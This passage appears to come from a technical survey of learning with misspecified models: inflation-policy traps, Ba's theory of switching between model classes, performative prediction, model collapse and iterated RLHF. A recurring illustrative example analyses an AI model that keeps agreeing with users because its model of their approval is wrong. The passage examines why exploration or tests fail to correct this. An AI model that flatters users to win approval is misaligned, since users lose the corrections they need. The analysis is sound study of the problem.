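If this trade-off held for planned changes too, the best target would be 2.5%. But once the government adopts that target, the public expects it, and unemployment returns to 5%. The new data fit the line unemployment = 7.5 − inflation, so the government raises its target to 3.75%. The target keeps rising towards 5%, where the fitted line is unemployment = 10 − inflation. Each round moves the target halfway to 5%, so g is 1/2, and the loop doubles the initial error from 2.5 points to 5. Inflation ends up at 5%, with unemployment no lower than it would have been without inflation.

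While its target stays the same, the government can't discover that planned inflation doesn't reduce unemployment, because its data show only the effects of surprises. It would have to vary the target to find out, but it has no reason to do so until it suspects the truth. Cho and colleagues call this an *experimentation trap*.

A modest change in the target would be very informative. Cho and colleagues set the typical disturbance to inflation at 0.3 points. With disturbances of that size, we calculate that if the target were 4% in half of the data and 5% in the other half, the fitted slope would shrink from −1 to about −0.26. Most of the apparent trade-off would disappear because unemployment would average 5% under both targets, and the government's best target would fall to about 1.5%.

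Such variation can arise by accident if the government gives recent observations more weight than old ones, as a forecaster might when the economy could be changing. An unusual run of disturbances can then make the trade-off look slightly weaker. The government lowers its inflation target a little, unemployment hardly changes, and the new data make the trade-off look weaker still, so the same feedback that produced high inflation now reduces it. Cho and colleagues find that disturbances only need to start moving beliefs away from the equilibrium, and that the average effect of learning then carries them most of the way to zero inflation.

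In the simulations, inflation stays near 5% for a while, drops quickly to about zero, and then gradually climbs back. Inflation can't stay at zero because surprise inflation does reduce unemployment. When the target is steady near zero, the government again sees only the effects of surprises, while the evidence from its earlier change of target loses weight. It rediscovers the trade-off and begins to exploit it. The cycle can repeat indefinitely, even though the economy has only one equilibrium and its structure never changes.

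The average wait for an escape grows exponentially as the government weights recent data less heavily, although Cho and colleagues observed escapes at every setting they simulated. Escapes are also more frequent if the government's model includes past inflation and unemployment. The government can then conclude that inflation reduces unemployment only temporarily, which is enough to make a patient government aim for almost no inflation.

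Sargent used this kind of account to explain the fall in American inflation in the 1980s. *Escaping Nash and Volatile Inflation* extends it to the greater stability of inflation in the 1990s, and suggests that the United Kingdom, the United States and other countries may have escaped from an equilibrium with volatile inflation. The simulations show that a change in policymakers' beliefs could make inflation fall suddenly without any change in the economy. To show that this happened in the 1980s, economists would need separate evidence of what policymakers believed at the time.

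## What exploration, tests and rival models can correct

The government in the experimentation trap could discover its mistake by varying its inflation target. *Exploration*, which means choosing actions that don't currently look best in order to learn about them, is the obvious cure for a learner that lacks evidence. It does less for the assistant that always agrees with easily pleased users, because that assistant's model class can't represent what exploration would reveal.

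### How much exploration the assistant needs

These users approve of agreement 70% of the time and of corrections 80% of the time, but the assistant assumes that the two rates add up to one. Suppose it habitually agrees, but corrects users in a fixed share e of rounds whatever it believes. Its best-fitting estimate of approval for agreeing is then

t = 0.7 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × e = 0.7 − 0.5e.

Agreeing looks better than correcting while t is above one half, so the assistant keeps its habit of agreeing until e exceeds 0.4. At e = 0.3, for example, it still predicts 55% approval for agreeing and 45% for correcting.

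When both approval rates are above one half, a formula by Xu and colleagues gives the threshold for e as (pS − 0.5)/(pS + pH − 1). If corrections really earn more, this threshold is below one half and rises toward it as the two rates converge. The two-parameter assistant has no such threshold.

A learner that starts exploring late needs to explore more, because the fit averages over the whole record. After 600 rounds of agreeing, the one-parameter assistant would need to make about 400 corrections in a row before correcting looked better than agreeing.

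Many learning algorithms also explore less as they grow more confident. If the assistant uses Thompson sampling, starts with equal weight on all values of t and gets 70 approvals from 100 agreements, its chance of drawing a model that favours correcting is then only about 1 in 36,000 per round. Dai and colleagues classify the outcomes of Thompson sampling with a misspecified model class, two actions and normally distributed payoffs. The learner's belief may concentrate on what they call the correct model, concentrate on an incorrect one, or stay divided indefinitely.

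### Checking the fit for each action

A little exploration still helps if the learner checks its predictions for each action separately. If the assistant corrects users in 10% of rounds, its best-fitting t is 0.65.

| Quantity | Model's prediction | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after agreeing | 65% | 70% |
| Approval after correcting | 35% | 80% |
| Approval overall | 62% | 71% |
| Approval after agreeing or disapproval after correcting ("heads") | 65% | 65% |

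In 200 rounds, the assistant makes about 20 corrections and users approve of about 16, while its model predicts 7. The gap is about four standard errors. If the model were right, 16 or more approvals would occur roughly once in 20,000 attempts.

The fault is harder to see in total approval, where the same 200 rounds give a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. It doesn't show at all in the frequency of "heads", which is the only number the assistant uses to fit t. An assistant that only updates within its model class will therefore never detect the fault.

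Such an assistant may not keep the record it would need. Under its model, the count of heads contains everything the data can reveal about t, so it has no reason to remember which action produced each head. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) describes work by Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein on people who overlook evidence in a similar way. These people would recognise that their model was wrong if they saw implausible data, but they only attend to data that the model treats as relevant.

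Even this test finds nothing wrong with an assistant that always agrees, and a failed test doesn't tell the learner what to believe instead.

### Giving each action equal weight

The assistant could also keep its model class and reweight its observations. If it corrects users in 10% of rounds and counts each correction nine times, both actions have equal weight in the fit. The best-fitting t is then (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45, so the assistant switches to correcting. Its predictions of 45% for agreeing and 55% for correcting are still poor, but they are in the right order.

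In this model class, equal weights give t = 0.5 + (pS − pH)/2, so they always favour the better action. They work because the class treats the two actions symmetrically, in that each extra point of approval for agreeing lowers approval for correcting by one point.

In a constructed variant, the predicted approval for correcting is 0.75 − t/2, so it falls by only half a point for each point that t rises. The two actions still have equal predicted approval when t is one half. With the same true rates and equal weights, however, the best fit now predicts approval of about 0.54 for agreeing and 0.48 for correcting, so the assistant goes on agreeing. It would switch only if corrections had more than 57% of the weight.

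The true return is 1, but no mixture of efforts raises the overconfident worker's estimate of it above 0.667, so no weighting removes the bias.

Comparing output at the two effort levels exposes her mistake. If she divides her time equally between them, her best-fitting return is about 0.615. She then expects average outputs of 1.23 without effort and 1.85 with it, but the actual averages are 1 and 2. If she also let her ability vary in the fit, those two averages would give her the correct values of both ability and return.

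### Switching to a rival that fits better

A learner needs a rule beyond Bayes' rule to replace the model class itself. The agent in Ba's theory uses one class at a time and compares it with a rival after each round. It computes the probability that each class gave to the whole record, averaged over the class's parameter values using their prior weights. The ratio of these probabilities is the *Bayes factor*. The agent switches when the Bayes factor in favour of the rival exceeds a fixed threshold above one, and it may later switch back.

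Ba says a class *persists* against a rival if the agent has some chance of ending up with the class for good. Her main theorem is that a class can persist against every possible rival, including the true process, exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner committed to the class has some chance of settling into. The theorem assumes finitely many actions, finitely many parameter values in each class, and one rival at a time.

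Suppose the assistant is practically certain that t = 0.7 and always agrees. A rival with the true approval rates also predicts 70% approval for agreeing, so the Bayes factor stays at about one however long the record grows. A rival with different predictions could get ahead by luck. But for any fixed rival, the ratio of its likelihood to that of the truth is a martingale that starts at one, so the chance that this ratio ever reaches 3 is at most one in three. If the threshold is 3, the assistant has at least about a two-thirds chance of never leaving its wrong class.

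This protection depends on the prior. If the assistant starts with equal weight on all values of t and gets 70 approvals from 100 agreements, a rival model that fixed t at 0.7 from the start has a Bayes factor of nearly nine in its favour. This is because the assistant's own model class includes 0.7 but spread its early predictions over many worse values. Ba proves that if the prior is too diffuse, there is some rival that the agent is sure to adopt.

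The same penalty can lead a learner to abandon a correct class. The assistant with two free parameters starts with equal weight on all pairs of approval rates and keeps agreeing. The same 100 rounds again favour the wrong one-parameter class, with its belief fixed at t = 0.7, by nearly nine to one. If the assistant switches, its estimate of approval for corrections falls from 50% to 30%, when the true rate is 80%. Ba concludes in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* that simple wrong models with entrenched priors can be more robust than complex correct ones.

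A learner can also abandon a correct model class because her prior within it is concentrated on something false. Ba (2025), in the *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”*, considers a reader who chooses between left-leaning, moderate and right-leaning news outlets when the truth is moderate. Her model class is correct, but she is nearly certain that the truth favours the left. She reads the left-leaning outlet and expects even more left-leaning reports than it publishes. Illustrative numbers put into Ba's formulas give an expected share of 90% and an actual share of 75%. A rival class that is wrong about the outlets' bias happens to predict the actual share exactly. As the reader's initial certainty approaches 100%, so does the chance that she replaces the correct class with the wrong one. She then settles on one of the two partisan outlets, whose reports keep fitting her new beliefs.

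A small amount of exploration makes these comparisons much more reliable. After 200 rounds in which the assistant corrects users 10% of the time, the true approval rates typically have a likelihood more than 10,000 times that of the best-fitting t. Exploration at that rate is more than enough for choosing between classes, though it would never change the assistant's choice within its own class.

Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence. We can see why if the two workers from the earlier example can choose only efforts of 0.5, 1 or 1.6, where 1 is best for both.

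- **The overconfident worker** settles on 0.5. She infers a return of 0.6 and correctly predicts her output of 1.5, so a rival with the right ability can't improve on her fit.
- **The underconfident worker** can't settle. At an effort of 1 she infers a return of 1.33 and prefers 1.6, but at 1.6 she infers 1.24 and prefers 1. No single return fits both results, so the evidence for a correct rival keeps growing.

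The underconfident worker can have a self-confirming equilibrium if she has a different set of efforts to choose from. Ba shows that the worker's bias survives only at some levels.

Adding rivals doesn't always help, because with unlimited rivals some will fit the noise in the record, and even the true model may fail to persist. Ba's main result still holds for a limited number of rivals if the switching threshold is high enough. The risk is greater if the agent compares only the best-fitting member of each class, because a larger class that contains the current one can never fit worse. Its advantage keeps fluctuating even when the smaller class is true, so a flexible enough rival eventually passes any fixed threshold. Averaging over the prior penalises that flexibility, but it also allows an entrenched wrong class to beat a flexible correct one.

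### Models that compete on results

A model that fits the data better may still lead to worse decisions. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study a population in which each generation inherits a model class, fits it to data from the previous generation's actions, and acts on the result. Classes whose users earn more become more common. Now and then, a few people adopt a larger class that contains the old one, and the paper examines whether they change how everyone behaves.

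If a larger class of models explains the existing data no better, its users can keep behaving as before. Every self-confirming equilibrium therefore resists every mutation to a larger class, even one that adds the true model. If the larger class explains the data better, its users' success depends on what the new fit leads them to do.

Fudenberg and Lanzani show this with the seller who charges 2 or 10. In their version, the steepest demand line she can consider has a slope of 10/3, and any share of low prices from 7/8 to 35/36 is an equilibrium. Suppose some sellers consider slightly more lines.

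When sellers charge 2 in more than about 97% of rounds, the old model class mainly fails to explain how much they sell at that price. The new sellers raise the intercept of their line, which makes 10 look best, and they earn less than the others. When sellers charge 10 more often, the old class mainly fails to explain how few units they sell at 10. The new sellers then choose a steeper line, charge 2, and prosper. Whether the same small improvement in the model class succeeds depends on the equilibrium, because the sellers' data differ between the two.

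A larger correction can overshoot. In another of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, the marginal tax rate jumps from one sixth to eleven twelfths just above the income people usually earn. People who believe that the tax is proportional to income work too hard. A few start to allow for a rising rate, but their data come from incomes near the jump, so they conclude that the rate rises steeply everywhere. They work so little that they earn less than the people who believe the tax is proportional, and the proportional model survives.

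More varied behaviour makes such mistakes less likely. The buyer who ignores selection never offers the highest price, so he learns nothing about the best objects, even if he starts allowing for a link between price and value. If his own taste varies, he sometimes offers the highest price, and allowing for that link then leads him to the best offer. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that a closed group of similar people is therefore more likely to keep a wrong model.

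Sometimes a new model does badly but still produces evidence that changes what other people do. Fudenberg and Lanzani describe how doctors came to prescribe thalidomide, a treatment for insomnia, for morning sickness after noticing a similarity between the two conditions. The drug severely harmed fetuses, and this harm revealed that it inhibits the growth of blood vessels. Doctors already believed that such a drug could slow myeloma, a cancer, so with this evidence they could later use thalidomide to treat it successfully, without relying on the new theory of morning sickness.

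These results cover only mutations that enlarge the original class of models, and many also depend on the size of the enlargement. A uniformly strict equilibrium resists any small enough enlargement when there are finitely many actions, but it may not when there is a continuum of actions, because even a slight change in the fit can lead to a slightly better action.

### When a wrong model earns more

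A single decision-maker who knows the true process can always do at least as well as one who doesn't. But in a game, opponents respond to a player's behaviour, so a false belief can make that behaviour more profitable. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* examines this possibility when players can recognise which group their opponent belongs to.

In a constructed example, two sellers face a price equal to 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If both understand the market, each produces 4 and earns 16. Suppose instead that one believes the price depends only on her own output, falling by half a unit for each unit she produces, and has to learn only the starting price. If she produces 6, a well-informed competitor does best to produce 3, and the price is 3. She infers a starting price of 6, which makes 6 her best output under her model. The price she observes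 therefore confirms her wrong belief, and she earns 18 while her competitor earns 9.

Her belief also adapts. If the price were 24 minus total output, she would infer a starting price of 12 and produce 12, again the most profitable output she could commit to. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* calls a bias like hers an "illusion of control". It gives conditions under which only a wrong class that still lets its users learn can displace the correct one. The conditions are that players face several possible games, the correct class falls short of the best commitment payoff in at least one of them, and no fixed belief can do better than the correct class across all of them.

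The advantage may not last as the wrong class spreads. When two sellers with the illusion of control meet, each produces 4.8 and earns about 11.5, below the 16 that two well-informed sellers each earn. Other wrong classes do badly when rare and well when common, because their users learn more useful beliefs from playing each other. A trial with a few users can therefore mislead us about how a model class would perform if most people used it.

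### Acting on the suspicion of being wrong

A learner that suspects its class is wrong may have no rival to adopt, but it can still choose more cautiously. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that values each action a by

Σ μ(θ) · min over p of [ average payoff under p + (1/λ) · KL(p ‖ M_θ(· | a)) ],

where μ(θ) is its belief in model θ. For each model, the agent imagines an unfavourable distribution of outcomes p, with a penalty for straying far from the model's own predictions. A larger λ reduces the penalty and makes the agent more cautious.

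Suppose the learner that thinks a fair coin has a 0.25 or 0.75 chance of heads sees every toss. It can bet on either side for a prize of 1 or take a safe 0.6. Most of the time it's nearly certain of one model, so it expects 0.75 from betting but earns 0.5 on average. A cautious learner values the bet at −(1/λ) · log(0.25 + 0.75e^(−λ)), where a higher λ means more caution. This value falls below 0.6 once λ exceeds about 1.36, so the learner takes the safe payment.

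Lanzani lets λ grow with the evidence that the models leave unexplained. Long-run behaviour then depends on how the agent reacts to the models' failures. Lenient agents blame too much on chance and end up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Demanding agents overreact and end up preparing for the worst case. Agents that judge their models by a likelihood ratio remain moderately concerned that the models are wrong, and their behaviour may settle or cycle. Lanzani proves that only this last reaction both guarantees the agent, in the long run, at least the payoff it could secure against any process and leaves no regret if the model class contains the truth.

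The theory fits some evidence about taxpayers. Lanzani cites a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which about 40% of people held beliefs that matched a simplified linear tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on it. People's concern about the simplification could explain the difference.

The assistant that always agrees has no unexplained evidence to make it cautious, and even a high λ wouldn't change its choice. Both of its actions give a reward of one for approval and zero otherwise, so caution lowers the value of both and the one with the higher predicted approval still ranks first. Caution protects a learner that has a safer option, but it doesn't correct a false comparison between two equally risky ones. In Lanzani's theory, even a learner whose model class is correct reaches only a self-confirming equilibrium.

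### Learning more slowly than Bayes' rule

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, change the updating rule instead. After each observation, their learner moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior.

The weight γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as one divided by the number of observations. Bervoets and colleagues prove that the learner's predictions then converge to those of the best-fitting *mixture* of its models, while a Bayesian learner's converge to those of the best single model. The learner with two permitted coins ends up with half its belief on each instead of swinging between them forever, and it correctly predicts that heads will come up half the time.

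The rule has to combine beliefs in this way. A learner that underreacts by raising each likelihood to a fixed power below one makes the same long-run predictions as one that uses Bayes' rule.

Running both rules on the same data could also test whether the class is misspecified. If the class contains the true process, both rules converge to it, so a lasting difference between their predictions shows that the class is misspecified. Agreement does not show that the class is correctly specified, because the best mixture may be a single wrong model. The test requires access to both learners. Someone who sees only how a learner's beliefs change may be unable to tell which rule it uses, since *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that many apparently non-Bayesian rules are indistinguishable from Bayesian updating with misspecified beliefs.

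The convergence theorem covers finitely many models and independent draws from a fixed source, so it doesn't apply to data from a learner's own outputs. Mixing models wouldn't correct the one-parameter assistant anyway, because the two approval rates still add up to one in every mixture of its models.

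## Repeated retraining of predictive and generative models

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank later retrains its model on whether borrowers defaulted, the old model has helped to produce the new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative* and works out when repeated retraining converges.

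Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously.

### Stable and optimal models

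Engineers deploy a model m, collect data, find the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploy that model next. A loss measures how badly a model does on a data point, for example by its squared error. The *distribution map* D assigns to each model m the distribution of data, D(m), that results from deploying it.

A model is *stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the first model produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest average loss when we judge each model on the data that model would produce.

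In a constructed example, the model is a single number m, the outcome y averages 1 + 0.25m, and the loss is m²/2 − ym. On fixed data, the average loss is smallest when m equals the average outcome, so repeated retraining from m = 0 gives 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, and approaches 4/3. When m is 4/3, the outcome also averages 4/3, so the model is stable.

The optimal model minimizes the average loss when its own effect on the outcome is included. That loss is m²/2 − m(1 + 0.25m) = m²/4 − m, which is smallest at m = 2, where it equals −1, compared with −0.889 at the stable model. But 2 is a poor forecast, because the outcome then averages only 1.5, and retraining would replace the model with 1.5.

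The two models differ because the loss is half the squared error minus y²/2. When the data are fixed, the second term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which model has the lowest loss. Once the model affects the outcome, that term favours models that raise y². If the loss were only the squared error, and the random variation around the average stayed the same, 4/3 would be both stable and optimal.

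Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means fitting the current data well, from *steering*, which means moving the data to where the loss is lower. An example by Perdomo and colleagues shows that steering can reduce the loss even under squared error. To use our own numbers, suppose a model predicts that each member of a group will say yes with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model correctly predicts 75%. The optimal model predicts 83%, when the true probability is 77%. The overestimate still lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because it makes people's answers more predictable.

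### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model, from any starting point, if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1.

The three constants measure different parts of the loop:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance we would have to shift probability to turn one into the other.
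- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the model, changes when a data point or the model moves.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, its minimum curvature as a function of the model.

Suppose two deployed models are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the models that best fit the two sets of data are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most ρ = βε/γ. In our example, ε is 0.25 and the other constants are 1, so each round leaves the model a quarter as far from 4/3 as it was before.

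The curvature condition is essential. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which m lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εm, and the loss is proportional to ym. This loss has no curvature, so the best fit is the end of the range with the opposite sign to the deployed model. Unless it starts at zero, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

Strong convexity also keeps stable and optimal models within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. If we restrict m to values between 0 and 2, the bound in our example is 1, and the actual distance is 2/3.

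### Stronger feedback

If the outcome averaged 1 + 1.5m instead, retraining from 0 would give 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and keep growing. The model −2 would still meet the definition of stable, since it produces an average outcome of −2. But retraining from any other starting point would move away from it, so it is repelling, like some of the Berk–Nash equilibria described earlier.

With one parameter, we can find −2 by solving an equation. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gets much harder with many parameters. Once ρ exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, and there is probably no efficient method for doing that. This is true even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly.

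*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) controls strong feedback by adding a penalty for large predictions. With squared error and a penalty equal to the square of the new prediction, each new model in our example predicts half the average outcome, (1 + 1.5m)/2, where m is the previous prediction. Retraining then converges to 2, but the average outcome is 4, twice the forecast. The paper is mainly about rankings, however, and these can still be correct. Suppose a video platform gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch for longer. If this feedback is equally strong for every video, the predictions end up proportional to the videos' underlying quality and rank them correctly.

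Predictions can rank videos in the wrong order when they increase viewing more for some videos than for others. In a constructed example, two videos would attract 1 and 1.2 minutes of viewing without promotion, and each predicted minute adds 0.5 minutes of actual viewing for the first and 0.25 for the second. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are 2 and 1.6 minutes. Both are exactly right, but they rank the worse video first. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that a strong enough penalty may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

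Some problems have no stable model. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so a model retrained on the latest data alternates between predicting 0 and 1. Outcomes jump like this when people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the predicted score below which schools offer help.

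Farina and Perdomo get around this by choosing at random among several models. They start with any *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss approaches or beats that of the best single model in hindsight. An equal mixture of the models it has deployed is approximately stable for any distribution map, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. Under squared error, refitting to all past data is a no-regret algorithm. In the cutoff example, it gives 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2.

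Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method for convex losses in which the number of models needed grows only with the number of parameters and the logarithm of the desired accuracy. When ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

### How stability compares with Berk–Nash equilibrium

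A stable model and a Berk–Nash equilibrium are both fixed points of a loop between fitting and acting. In performative prediction, engineers deploy whichever model fits best, and this rule replaces the optimal-action condition of Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the best-fitting model also minimizes KL divergence, as in Berk–Nash equilibrium.

A stable model isn't necessarily misspecified, though. The model at 4/3 correctly forecasts the average outcome. It is misspecified only if we interpret it to mean that the outcome would average 4/3 whatever the engineers deployed. A learner who believed that would be in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because its data would fit its belief and 4/3 would look like the best choice.

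Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to change them. Earlier rounds of retraining can be more informative. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to measure the feedback when the response is linear and doesn't change over time. In our example, the models 0, 1 and 1.25 differ by steps of 1 and 0.25, so the feedback strength is the ratio of the second step to the first, 0.25. From this we can calculate both the stable model and the optimal one. Once retraining has reached the stable model, 4/3, the steps are zero and we can't measure the feedback from new rounds.

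### When the model of the feedback is wrong

To find an optimal model, engineers can estimate the distribution map and choose the model that performs best under the estimate. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) studies this approach when the class of candidate maps excludes the true one. The best-fitting map then depends on which models the engineers have tried, as with misspecified learners in economics.

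Suppose we keep the loss from our example, but the outcome averages 1 + 0.5m − 0.1m², and the engineers consider only straight lines.

| How the engineers choose | Model | True average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a line to results from m = 0 and m = 1 | 5 | 7.50 |
| Fit a line to results from m = 0 and m = 3 | 1.67 | −1.20 |
| Retrain until stable | 1.53 | −1.17 |
| Know the true map | 1.83 | −1.22 |

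The first line fits its two averages perfectly, but engineers who follow it end up far outside the range they have tried, where the model no longer affects the outcome. Simple retraining does much better, although it doesn't account for the feedback. The second line is also wrong, but it gives a nearly optimal model because it is based on a wider range of trials.

*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) instead optimizes for the worst case in a set of maps around the engineers' best guess of how deploying a model changes the data. According to a survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), this can keep the true loss low even if the guess is badly wrong. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) simulates curved responses and fits them with straight lines. Its 95% confidence intervals cover their target at the expected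 rate, but that target is the best model under the best-fitting line, which may differ from the truly optimal model.

Neural networks raise a separate difficulty because their losses usually aren't convex. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) therefore aims only for a model whose average loss on its own data has zero slope. Training would stop at such a model even if a very different one fitted the same data better. Xie (2025), in *SPRINT-SVRG*, gives a faster algorithm that approaches such a model, but only to within an error that depends on the sensitivity ε. Both guarantees are therefore weaker than Berk–Nash equilibrium.

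### Generators trained on their own samples

A generative model learns a distribution and produces new samples from it. If engineers train the next version only on those samples, the distribution map takes its simplest form, in which D(m) is the model's own distribution. Every model is then stable, since no other model can fit its samples better on average. Hardt notes that with unlimited samples, retraining would never change the model.

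With limited samples, a correctly specified generator does change from round to round. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution and the generator can represent any normal distribution. In each round, engineers draw 100 samples from the current generator and refit it by maximum likelihood. The fitted variance is on average 99% of the previous one, because it measures spread around the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them than the current generator's mean does. After 100 rounds, the generator keeps on average about 37% (0.99^100) of its original variance. Researchers call this kind of degradation *model collapse*.

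The average understates how much variance a typical run loses. We calculate that half of all runs keep less than about 13% of the variance, while a few runs keep much more by chance and raise the average. Correcting the 1% bias would keep the average variance constant, but the median would still fall to about 36% of its starting value, because random gains and losses multiply from round to round.

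The generator's mean also wanders, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from its starting value. If many laboratories ran the process independently, their pooled samples would have the original variance on average, but each laboratory's generator would produce a narrow range of values around a different mean.

This collapse comes from accumulated sampling error. The generator's model class contains the true distribution, and the generator does not settle on a self-confirming false model. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) shows why the same errors do less harm in other retraining problems. If each round multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most α < 1, and each fit is off by at most η, the long-run error is at most η/(1 − α). With α = 0.25 and η = 0.1, this limit is about 0.13. A generator trained only on its own samples has α = 1, so later rounds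 do not shrink earlier errors.

A misspecified generator can also confirm itself. Suppose the real values are −1 and 1, equally often, and engineers fit a normal distribution to them. The fitted distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, so about 38% of its samples fall within half a unit of zero, where there are no real data. Comparing the samples with the real values would expose the mistake. But if the samples replace the real values as training data, the next generator is trained on data that really are normal, and a normal distribution fits them perfectly even though it is the wrong model for the real values.

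Systematic errors can also build up from round to round. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses diffusion models that receive some fresh real data in every round. It separates four sources of error in training and sampling, and finds that truncation alone is enough to make the models drift from the real distribution.

### Replacing or accumulating data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) points out that most early studies of collapse replaced the old data in every round, whereas in practice data tend to accumulate. Its experiments include diffusion models that generate the shapes of molecules and autoencoders that generate images. When the researchers kept the earlier data and added each round's samples, the models did not collapse.

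The normal distribution shows why accumulating data can prevent collapse. If engineers start with 100 real values and add 100 generated ones each round, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the pool, so its sampling error has little effect. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that the average variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the true variance, where n is the number of real values at the start. With 100 real values, the generator keeps at least 98% of the true variance on average. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulation avoids collapse for models in general only under certain regularity conditions.

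To converge to the truth, the generator also needs new real data. Turgeman and Tirer measure the real data added in each round as a share of all data collected so far. The fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when these shares add up to infinity. Engineers don't have to know which samples are real. If batches are of equal size, any constant fraction of real data per batch is enough, and the fraction can shrink towards zero if it does so slowly. For example, a fraction of 1/log t in round t is enough, but 1/√t is not. Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, with different fractions of real data, and the results were in line with their theory.

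However, convergence can be extremely slow. Ignoring sampling error, Hardt calculates how quickly an initial error fades in a language model. If 10% of each new batch is real and engineers keep all the data, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds as they have already run. If they train only on the latest batch, it takes about seven more rounds. Keeping old generated data reduces the effect of new sampling errors but also preserves the model's old mistakes. Training only on the latest batch removes old mistakes faster but leaves the model more exposed to new sampling errors. For a generator that fits a normal distribution, with batches of 100, we estimate that the variance of the fitted mean would level off at about 5% of the variance of the data under this method, while it would eventually fall to zero if engineers kept all the data.

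Whether accumulation prevents collapse also depends on how collapse is defined. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as degrading performance and warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, accumulation alone does badly. When the pool has grown to 10,000 values, only the first 100 of them real, the normal generator still has about 98% of its variance, but the expected squared error of its mean is about 160 times what 10,000 real values would give.

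## Reward models trained on a policy's outputs

A generator trained on its own samples learns only to imitate them. Developers of language models also want outputs better than those a model already produces, so they collect judgements of its outputs, fit a reward model to predict those judgements, and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The language model is the policy, and its outputs determine what the reward model can learn.

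### The training loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the process out as an algorithm. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a set.
2. An overseer picks the better answer in each pair.
3. Engineers fit a reward model R to these comparisons.
4. Engineers train the policy to earn high scores from R.

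They can stop there, or go back to the first step with the new policy.

The fitting step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns two scores into a probability. For a prompt x and answers y₀ and y₁,

P(y₀ beats y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. Engineers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, so by White's theorem the fitted model approaches the best-fitting reward model in its class as the number of comparisons from a fixed source grows.

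In the last step, engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, so the new policy π maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two policies. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales, so small differences in score can have large effects when β is small. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it leads to, rather than by its average prediction error.

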